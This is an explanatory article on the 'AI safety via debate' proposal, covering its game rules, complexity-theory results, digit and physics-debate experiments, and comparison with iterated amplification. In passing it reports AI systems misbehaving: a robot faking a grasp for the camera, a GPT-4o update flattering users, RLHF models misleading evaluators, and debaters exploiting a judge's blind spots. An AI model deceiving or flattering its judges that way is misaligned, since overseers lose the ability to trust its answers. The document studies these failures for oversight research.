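# AI safety via debate: the protocols, their assumptions and the evidence

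## What is AI safety via debate, and what problem is it meant to solve?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, a person or model that is weaker or less informed than they are, and the judge's verdict determines their rewards. Proponents hope that honest arguments will win because an equally skilled opponent can expose a lie. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the idea in 2018. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check without help.

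### Where approval fails

A person can teach a system some tasks, such as picking up a block, by demonstrating them for it to imitate. There are other tasks that a person can't perform but can recognize when they are done correctly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each pair, a model learned to predict those choices, and the robot was trained to score well according to that model. Developers now use much the same method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots.

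*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder tasks, in which a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after reading an explanation of it. On such tasks, training on human approval rewards answers that look good, whether or not they are. In a small example from the 2017 project, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers had to notice this before they could fix it, which they did by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

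A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

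People also judge AI answers poorly when they are paid to get it right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates very hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment of whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Shown only the answer, participants judged correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. When they also saw an explanation arguing for the answer, they accepted more of the right answers (74.0%, up from 60.4%) and slightly more of the wrong ones (58.0%, up from 54.2%). With 25 people per condition, the rise in wrong acceptances could easily be noise, but the explanation did not make wrong answers easier to spot. A text arguing both for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers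 to 46.9%. This is mildly encouraging for debate, although a single model wrote both sides and neither side was competing to win.

Whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead is less clear. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that after such training people approved more of a model's answers even though correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 18.3 on programming problems. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code and reported serious bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The pipeline cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was not given the story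 at all. They re-ran one setting with the bugs fixed and a newer model. Training then raised accuracy to 72%, and the misleading behaviour towards the reward model disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original numbers are probably weak evidence, but the corrected run does show correct answers being rewarded once the reward model had access to the story. Debate aims to reward correct answers just as reliably when the judge cannot take in the whole story.

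One remedy is to have a second AI point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the second AI may be wrong in a way the judge can't see, so its criticism needs checking too, and so does any objection to that criticism. Irving and colleagues extend this exchange into a debate, in which the two sides keep answering each other until the judge knows enough to decide. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares this to expert witnesses before a jury, whose members know less than either expert but may still see who has the better argument.

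### The game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to raise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Because human time is scarce, Irving and colleagues expect a model trained on human verdicts to judge most debates.

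The proposal depends on debate being a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Rewarding both debaters when both are honest would soften the contest, but nobody has a definition of honesty that the training process could apply. Two debaters with a shared reward could settle on the same consistent lie and both be rewarded for it. In a zero-sum game, each debater gains by exposing the other's lies.

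The two debaters are normally copies of one model, which improves by debating itself. This method, called self-play, produced very strong programs for Go and chess. It keeps the debaters about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. It also means that the model faces a weak opponent early in training and a stronger one as it improves.

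Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to lie, whereas someone in a courtroom or debating competition must defend the assigned side even if it is false. If both debaters believe the same answer, they can both give it and compete to support it better. A debater may also argue that the question is too hard to settle, provided it can defend that claim against an opponent who disagrees. Debate would be useless, though, if pleading ignorance always won. Experimenters do often assign one debater a false answer to find out whether honesty wins, as Irving and colleagues did in a small test with images of handwritten digits.

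Debate produces a training signal. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a single transcript gives little reason to trust the winner, because the loser may have missed the decisive criticism. The transcript becomes evidence once the opponent argues well, which it learns to do through long training. After that, a model can answer directly, without holding a debate.

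### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues explain the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and the judge doesn't know whether there is a better choice. Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer, and the judge leans towards it. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge hadn't thought of this and returns to favouring Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

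The judge could have felt sure at two points while still missing something, so the judge's confidence is a poor signal for when to stop. The debate instead ends when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

The debate left out many possible arguments, such as Bali's nicer beaches and Alaska's pleasantly warm summers. Each of these points has replies, which have replies of their own, and together they form a tree. The full reason why one destination is better lies in the whole tree, but the judge saw only one path through it. That path is informative because the debaters chose it. If Alice had known a better defence of Alaska than the passport, she would have used it, so if her best line fails, her other lines would presumably have failed too. Similarly, the right opening move in Go depends on an astronomical number of possible continuations,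 but a novice can learn something about the opening by watching two strong players finish one game and counting the score. In both cases, the inference depends on the skill of the debaters or players.

For the same reason, a debater only has to refute one of its opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. If Bob had to rebut everything Alice said, the debate would have to cover the whole tree of arguments.

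If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii instead of raising the passport issue, she would have lost, even if Hawaii were the best destination, because she would have had no reply to Bob's objection that Bali was better than Alaska. In training, this rule teaches Alice to open with Hawaii, since Bob can win by naming any destination better than her first answer. It also means that a single debate can end with a mediocre answer winning, as Bali does here, because that answer only has to beat the opening one.

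### What it would mean for the game to work

A protocol is the full set of rules for a debate: who speaks when, what the debaters may show, and how the verdict determines the reward. Four terms from game theory and the theory of proofs describe what a good protocol must achieve.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, because no driver would do better by switching sides alone, and so is everyone driving on the right. A game with several equilibria may settle into any of them, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions.

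A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger condition than being part of an equilibrium. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the dominant strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Bidding more can only make you win at a loss, and bidding less can only make you miss a profitable purchase. If honesty were dominant in debate, a debater would have no reason to lie, even against a weak opponent. If honesty is only part of an equilibrium, it is sure to be a best strategy only against an opponent who is also playing well.

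Completeness and soundness come from the study of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. The verifier should accept valid statements and reject invalid ones with high probability (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The argument narrows to one call to a software library, and then to which version of that library the live system runs, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code. Completeness means that if the change works, a coder who defends it honestly wins. Soundness means that if the change has a bug, an honest reviewer can defeat whoever defends it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a judge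 who rejects every change, for example, never lets a bug through.

### The central claim and the three hopes

The proposal rests on one claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues do not prove this, and they call it an empirical matter for any particular setting. Their intuition is that a liar under questioning has to keep adding lies. In an informal game at OpenAI, two people could see a photograph of a cat or a dog and a judge could not. If the honest player pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar had to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass. But grass would also show green above or below that spot, so the liar needed another lie to cover the first. The honest player tended to win, and the staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a chance. The result is suggestive, but the players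 were colleagues in a casual game, using pictures that any of them could recognise.

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Self-play addresses much of the concern about ability. The reward is meant to produce truthfulness, so truthfulness is not a separate assumption, but this works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Chen and colleagues also trace the problem to that condition.

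If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope for three further things. One is that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They reason that a debater loses by telling a lie the opponent can refute, so lying stops being a winning strategy. This requires an opponent who finds the refutation and a judge who recognises it, and judges may fail when they have to weigh many strands of evidence together or follow a concept they don't understand. The supporting theorem, that ideal debates can settle a large class of problems known as PSPACE, assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. Real training also only gets close to an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters there would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and they concede that this is "far from a solid argument."

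They also hope that ordinary training methods can find these equilibria and stay there. Their evidence is the record of self-play in board games and video games, though they knew of no theory explaining why it should converge. In one failure they describe, both debaters become honest and, with no lies left to catch, lose the skill of catching them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but isn't guaranteed to. In another failure, the judge's opinion swings with every new statement until the end. This would at least be easy to detect by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

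The remaining hope is that a model trained through debate will be about as capable as one trained with no safety measures. Otherwise, developers may not adopt the method. The proposal offers only arguments for and against this hope. Arguing a case may take more capacity than knowing the answer, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that debaters use more computation than a model trained to answer directly. But looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, and a strong model might do it even without debate training.

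## How could a weak judge settle questions far beyond its own ability?

The clearest support for the idea that a weak judge can oversee much stronger debaters comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple computer program and worked out which questions two debaters could settle in front of it. If the debaters play perfectly, a short debate can settle questions whose full justification is vastly longer than anything the judge could read.

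### One more reply, one level higher

Suppose first that the judge, H, works alone and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ, a typical exponential, is about 10³⁰. The yes-or-no questions that such a judge can answer make up the class P. One example is whether a program that always stops quickly crashes on a particular input, which the judge can find out by running the program.

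It is harder to find out whether the software crashes on any input at all. If inputs are 100 binary digits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. But if Alice finds one that causes a crash, the judge only has to run the software once, on that input. The class NP consists of questions like this, where a quick check can confirm a "yes" once somebody supplies the evidence.

An even harder question is whether some shorter program behaves exactly like the original. Alice can propose one, but the judge can't tell on its own whether it matches the original on every input. Bob can search for an input on which the two programs differ. If he finds one, the judge runs both programs on it and rules against Alice. If the programs match, no such input exists, so Bob can't refute her. This question belongs to a class called Σ₂P, one level above NP, and each further reply in the debate lets the judge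 settle questions one level higher.

In the table below, ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for every", and H(q, x, y) is the judge's verdict on question q after statements x and y. The last column gives the training methods that Irving and colleagues match to each level.

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes when | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning, from answers that people provide |
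| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning, with people judging the results |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many in the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided its state at any moment is small enough to write down. Most complexity theorists expect each level to contain problems that lower levels do not.

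### Why optimal play gives the right answer

The main theorem of Irving and colleagues is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

The proof is short because it starts from a textbook result. For any PSPACE problem there is a polynomial-time program H, and a polynomial number of statements, such that the answer to q is yes exactly when

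∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

Let H be the judge. Alice argues for "yes" and chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, while Bob argues for "no" and chooses the statements in between. The debater on the true side can always force a win. If the true answer is yes, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge finds for her. If the true answer is no, the formula is false and its negation is true. Negating the formula swaps "there exists" and "for every", so Bob has a winning reply to anything Alice says.

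*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a debate by these two conditions and proves that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the transcript.

The argument depends mostly on a textbook result, which shows how to turn an enormous computation into a short game by repeatedly cutting the disputed claim in half.

### Counting primes by argument

Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob then picks the half he says is wrong. They repeat this on the half he picked until one number is left.

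| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she had to put it somewhere, because her two counts must add up to the total she has already given. If that total is false, at least one of the counts is false too. If she had answered six, she could have given true counts throughout, and she would have been right about whichever number Bob's choices led to. Her best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start.

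The judge did four additions and one test for primality. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a count up to about a million takes 20 rounds. A count over all numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 rounds, although there are about 10³⁰ such numbers. The fastest direct method that Irving and colleagues cite would need very roughly 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) steps to compute that count. The debate reduces only the judge's work, because Alice still needs the true count for each range to defend it, and Bob needs it to see which half is false.

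Halving also works for an average over a large data set, since the average of the whole follows from the averages of its parts. But the judge has to understand which part is in dispute. A person can easily understand "the numbers from 9 to 16", but if a set of a million medical records is split in half, there may be no way to describe either half that a person would find meaningful.

The same method checks a long simulation. Alice states what state a process is in after 512 steps and after 1,024. Bob says which half contains the error, and Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks against the rules.

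The same method proves the textbook result. A machine with limited memory has a limited number of possible states, so if it ever stops, it does so within exponentially many steps. Repeated halving reduces these to a single step in polynomially many rounds.

### Earlier results on competing players

Complexity theorists knew this long before anyone applied it to AI safety. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) described a computer whose computation branches in two ways. At some points it succeeds if any branch succeeds, and at others only if all of them do. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains this as a game in his blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2006). One player chooses the branch at the first kind of point, the opponent chooses at the second, and the machine accepts when the first player has a winning strategy.

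Chandra and his co-authors proved that such a machine, given polynomial time, solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. They used the halving argument, with a guessed midpoint and a check on both halves, to show that it can solve all of them. To show that it can solve no others, they proved that an ordinary machine can work through the whole tree of moves one line at a time, storing little more than its current position in the tree. So no choice of polynomial-time judge would let a debate of polynomial length settle problems outside PSPACE.

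The PSPACE ceiling depends on both debaters seeing all of each other's exchanges with the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a model, studied by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian in 1997, in which two opposed provers communicate privately with the judge. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, such games with polynomially many turns can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger. Secrecy helps because a prover who hasn't heard the other's exchanges cannot tailor its answers to them. Cross-examination, which puts questions to separate copies of a debater, uses the same principle and raises the ceiling further, to a class called NEXP.

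The mathematics in the 2018 proposal was mostly old. Irving and colleagues added the idea that a person could replace the judge program and trained models could replace the all-powerful players.

### What Go adds

Two players can debate whether Black wins from a Go position by playing the game out, and even a novice can judge the result by counting the score. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as a debate model with the rules of the game as its judge. It reached superhuman strength through self-play, even though no human could have graded its moves one by one.

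The Go result is evidence that training on an easy judgment of who won can produce abilities far beyond the judge's own. It is weaker evidence about debate with human judges, because a human judge can pick the wrong winner, which can't happen under the rules of Go.

Go also shows why the length limit matters. Professional games rarely last more than 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed legal games that last more than 10⁴⁷. If a debate allows only 100 moves, a debater can argue that the position can't be resolved within that limit, and prove it by holding out for 100 moves against an opponent trying to finish quickly. The judge then learns that the debate can't settle the question, which is better than getting a wrong answer.

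### Where the analogy is weakest

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and they don't expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They draw the more modest conclusion that, in principle, the models and their training may limit what a debate-trained system can do honestly, rather than the weakness of the supervisor. That conclusion depends on three assumptions.

The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call too strong in their work on prover-estimator debate. Real models have limited computing power, so they cannot count the primes among 10³⁰ numbers by brute force. If Bob knows that a total is wrong but not which half of the count contains the error, he can only guess.

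The theorem also assumes optimal play, and its guarantee may not hold even in a slightly weaker form when the players are good but imperfect. In the prime-counting game, if Bob once chooses the wrong half, everything Alice says from then on is true and he can't recover.

The assumption that the judge never makes a mistake is probably the hardest of the three to meet. Suppose the judge wrongly believes 15 is prime but is right about the other fifteen numbers. This one error makes the judge get the count wrong in every well-played debate. Alice can win every time by claiming seven primes and telling the truth everywhere except on the path to 15. If she gives the true count of six, Bob steers the debate to 15 and beats her.

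Random errors do much less damage. If the judge gets one test in sixteen wrong by chance, the honest side still wins fifteen debates out of sixteen, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. But skilled players can find a fixed error and steer the debate towards it. Something like this happened when Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge's errors on randomly chosen pixels were fairly scattered, but successful lies clustered on 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9.

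Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity matters. They leave open whether people are above it. The prime example suggests that a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is above the threshold, because even one mistake matters if a debater can reliably steer the debate to it.

P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is an imperfect model of what a human judge can work out. Multiplying a trillion numbers together is in P, but nobody could do it by hand, because polynomial time only limits how work grows with the size of a problem, and a human judge has a fixed amount of patience. The theorem also allows a different judge program for each problem, whereas human judges already have beliefs and can at most be given instructions.

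### Why halving fails for random processes

Even with perfect players and a perfect judge, the halving method fails when the disputed process involves chance. Suppose a gambler wins £1 whenever a fair coin lands heads and loses £1 whenever it lands tails. After 1,024 tosses, the gambler will usually be within about £64 of the starting point. Alice claims that a typical run leaves the gambler £1,024 ahead, and £512 ahead at the midpoint. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice gives the new midpoint, and after ten rounds they are arguing about one toss, which Alice says came up heads. That is plausible, as is every other step she describes, although the chance of the whole run is one in 2¹⁰²⁴.

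The theorem still holds, because the question can include a fixed list of all the coin tosses, which makes the process deterministic. But the debaters would then have to work out exactly what happens in that one run. Irving and colleagues think real models probably couldn't learn to do this, especially for chaotic processes, where tiny differences grow quickly.

They considered two other remedies but left the problem open. Bob could point to a suspicious quantity, such as the complete absence of tails, but they doubt that every misleading run contains such a sign. He could also offer a second plausible run that ends differently, to show that a single run can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could do the same to discredit a typical run.

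Five years later Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found an answer that gives up halving. The debate goes through the process one step at a time, and at each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as 1, which in the gambler's case could stand for heads.
2. Each side gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of its opponent.
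3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
4. If the result is no greater than Alice's stated probability, the step comes out as 1. Otherwise it comes out as 0.
5. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that Alice stated a false probability. The judge then estimates the true one by sampling, for instance by asking many people the same question, and rules on whether Alice was close enough.

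The sum is random as long as either number is, so Alice can no longer pick a lucky run. She can still misstate each probability slightly, and over a thousand steps those small errors may add up. The protocol therefore also requires a Lipschitz condition, under which the probability of the final answer may be off by at most K times ε if no single probability is off by more than ε. The number of human judgments grows with K². For a process of T steps, K can be as large as roughly T, and the method saves the judge work only when K is well below the square root of T. It therefore helps mainly with processes in which small errors tend to cancel out rather than build up.

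### Debate and iterated amplification

Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, a proposal that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes in full. Unlike debate, amplification has no opponents. A person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly. In the next round its copies are a little better, so the person can build better answers from them for the model to train on.

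In the ideal limit, the model imitates a massive tree of humans consulting each other, as *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it. Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network, with a simple program standing in for the person. The model learned nearly as efficiently as one trained on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, compared with tens of millions of solved problems for ordinary training. The experiment did not test whether people can break up real problems this way, because the researchers chose puzzles that a short program could split.

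Debate corresponds to a definition of PSPACE by games of polynomial length, and amplification to a definition by recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure calls copies of itself on smaller problems. To count the primes from 1 to 16, amplification splits the question into two questions about the halves of that range, then four, then eight, until sixteen copies each test one number and their counts are added together on the way back up. A debate uses the same tree of questions but follows only one path down it, which the debaters choose. Chandra and colleagues described their branching machine recursively, as processes that report back to the ones that started them, while *Favorite Theorems* describes the same machine as a game.

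The match between debate and amplification is not perfect. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that an ideally trained amplified model can solve every problem in EXP, which plain debate probably cannot. To follow a very long computation, a person asks what the machine was doing at step i, and whoever answers asks about step i − 1. The number i needs few digits even when it is exponentially large, so the chain of questions can become exponentially deep. The 2018 comparison holds only if the depth stays polynomial. Neither result helps much in choosing between the two methods, since no real model will be ideally trained.

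Irving and colleagues divide amplification into three modules: an answerer that answers questions, a questioner that produces subquestions, and a checker that combines the subanswers into a final answer. The answerer resembles one debater and the checker resembles the judge. The questioner takes the place of the other debater, but it learns by imitating the subquestions people ask, whereas a debater learns by trying to beat its opponent. Amplification therefore has one strong model, the answerer, and two stand-ins for humans, whereas in debate both debaters are strong models and only the judge stands in for a human.

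Christiano and his co-authors point out that amplification and debate differ in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, each subquestion goes to an independent copy with no stake in the original question, whereas in debate it goes to a debater who is already defending a position. The debater therefore has a motive to slant its answers, but its opponent has a motive to expose this. Amplification removes the motive to slant answers and, in its basic form, the motive to expose slanted ones.

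Debate does better than amplification when there are many alternatives and little depth. Suppose a traveller can compare any two holiday destinations and there are 1,024 to choose from. If Alice names one and Bob tries to name a better one, two statements are enough, because Bob does the searching. In amplification, a person who can only compare pairs has to run something like a knockout tournament, which takes ten levels. This difference matters most when finding the right subquestion is beyond human ability. An expert might never think to ask about one line in a huge program, but a debater has a strong incentive to find that line if it would win the debate.

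Developers can combine features of debate and amplification. They could train amplification's questioner to help the checker expose inconsistencies in the answerer's replies, which would add self-play to amplification and remove debate's advantage when there are many alternatives. They could also train debaters on human-written statements, which would make debate more like amplification. Other differences are adjustable too. Debate as first proposed gives one reward for a whole game and uses reinforcement learning, while the simplest forms of amplification give feedback at each step and use supervised learning.

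The choice also affects what each method assumes about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge, while basic amplification assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie with questions a human would think to ask. Training the questioner as an opponent removes the restriction to questions a human would think of, but a questioner trained to make answers look inconsistent needs a checker it can't fool.

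## How can a debater be held to one story?

In the prime-counting game, Alice has to stick to the total she has already given. People arguing in ordinary language can deny that they meant what the other side attacked, or change the subject. Researchers have tried to stop this by having debaters state their answers in advance, show evidence that nobody can fake, narrow the dispute to one small claim, or question copies of their opponent that don't know how the debate has gone.

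### Committing to an answer

Irving and colleagues measured the value of commitment in their 2018 experiment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw an image that was hidden from the judge. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen six, or four in a harder version. The judge was a neural network already trained to recognise digits from a few random inked pixels.

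In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit before anyone revealed a pixel, and the judge chose between the two named digits. To give the liar its best choice, the researchers replayed the game on each image once for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the liar as the winner if any of them fooled the judge. In the other version, the liar did not name a digit, and it won if the judge's top guess among all ten digits was wrong.

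| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Debate beat random pixels in both versions, but with four pixels, more than two thirds of the gain came from the commitment. If the image shows a 4 and the liar has committed to 9, the honest debater only needs pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. If the liar hasn't committed, the honest debater must rule out all nine other digits with the same few pixels, and the liar can wait to see which digits remain possible. The figures in the table average over who moves first. With four pixels and no commitment, an honest debater who moved first won only 51.0% of the time, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

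The debaters chose each pixel by a search that tried 10,000 possible continuations against the judge itself, and neither debater was a trained model. The results therefore show roughly what happens under near-perfect play in a tiny game, but not whether models would learn to play that way.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

The debaters could not lie about a pixel, although the liar could pick misleading ones. They could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains why successful lies clustered on certain digits.

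In the informal cat-or-dog game, each player can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. Alice can still state the colour of any pixel without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so by not doing so he effectively admits that she is right. The threat of one reveal is enough to discourage lies about every pixel, provided the players can narrow their disagreement to a single pixel.

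The same method works when the material is too long for the judge to read. A debater can show part of a web page, or a small region of an enormous image. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes early experiments on reading comprehension in which the judge saw only short verified quotes from the text. A debater can also warn the judge about an opponent's harmful answer by revealing only a small part of it. But a debater has to be able to reveal the decisive fact; two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed, for example, if nobody ever shows the coin.

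Evidence also can't settle a dispute until the debaters reach a point that it bears on. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows easily from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know most of the words in either statement, so the debaters have to narrow their disagreement to one inference simple enough to check. The judge may still not know what its terms mean, but can perhaps see whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

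### What happened when people debated physics

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested whether people could narrow a dispute in this way. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both understood the physics, but the judges didn't. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

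The first debates were free-form, with the two sides taking turns writing up to 350 characters. The team first planned to have crowd workers judge the transcripts, but they tend to rush. The team then used better judges who could talk to the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Debaters often deflected questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked the honest debater a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions still needed answers, and debaters often repeated their most persuasive points in slightly different words.

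Liars also gained by breaking the question down in a misleading way and then filling in the parts with claims that were individually true. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this breakdown did worse than one who could present a positive case.

The team responded with a more structured format:

1. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time. Each has a main claim and two to four supporting claims, in at most 250 characters altogether.
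2. Each debater then objects to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. An objection can attack a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. The debater on the receiving end concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team let the liar choose which one, to make the test harder for honesty.
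5. When nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

A liar can no longer ignore an objection. Because both sides write at once, neither can impose a framework before the other has offered one. Judging is also easier because the judge no longer has to weigh two large cases against each other. The team told judges to assume that exactly one debater was honest, so a judge could accept anything both debaters agreed on and rule against any debater caught in a lie.

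That instruction is safe if both debaters play optimally and honesty beats every lie. But early in training both models may be lying, and a judge who looks for perfect honesty may give them no reward for lying less. A commenter on *Writeup* suggested that this reward might arise anyway, because the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. This depends on judges punishing even lies that have little to do with the question, and a debater caught lying will argue that its lie was irrelevant.

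Conceded objections are also hard to interpret. The team told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection after a full debate. But a liar with only a 10% chance of winning has reason to try any objection with a better chance than that. An honest debater may also concede a weak objection because conceding is easier than contesting it. The team doubted that their instruction was right.

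The choice of questions probably also favoured debate. The team avoided questions without one clear answer, and had trouble with one about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody could explain why.

### Counting the same prime twice

Narrowing the dispute created a new problem, because a short claim taken out of a longer argument loses its context, and the dishonest debater can then decide what it meant.

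The team illustrated this with prime numbers. Suppose a liar says that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar supports this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The liar lists 2, 3 and 5 if the honest debater attacks the first claim, or 5 and 7 if the honest debater attacks the second. The liar can defend either claim by itself, because "between" can include the endpoints, but the total counts 5 twice.

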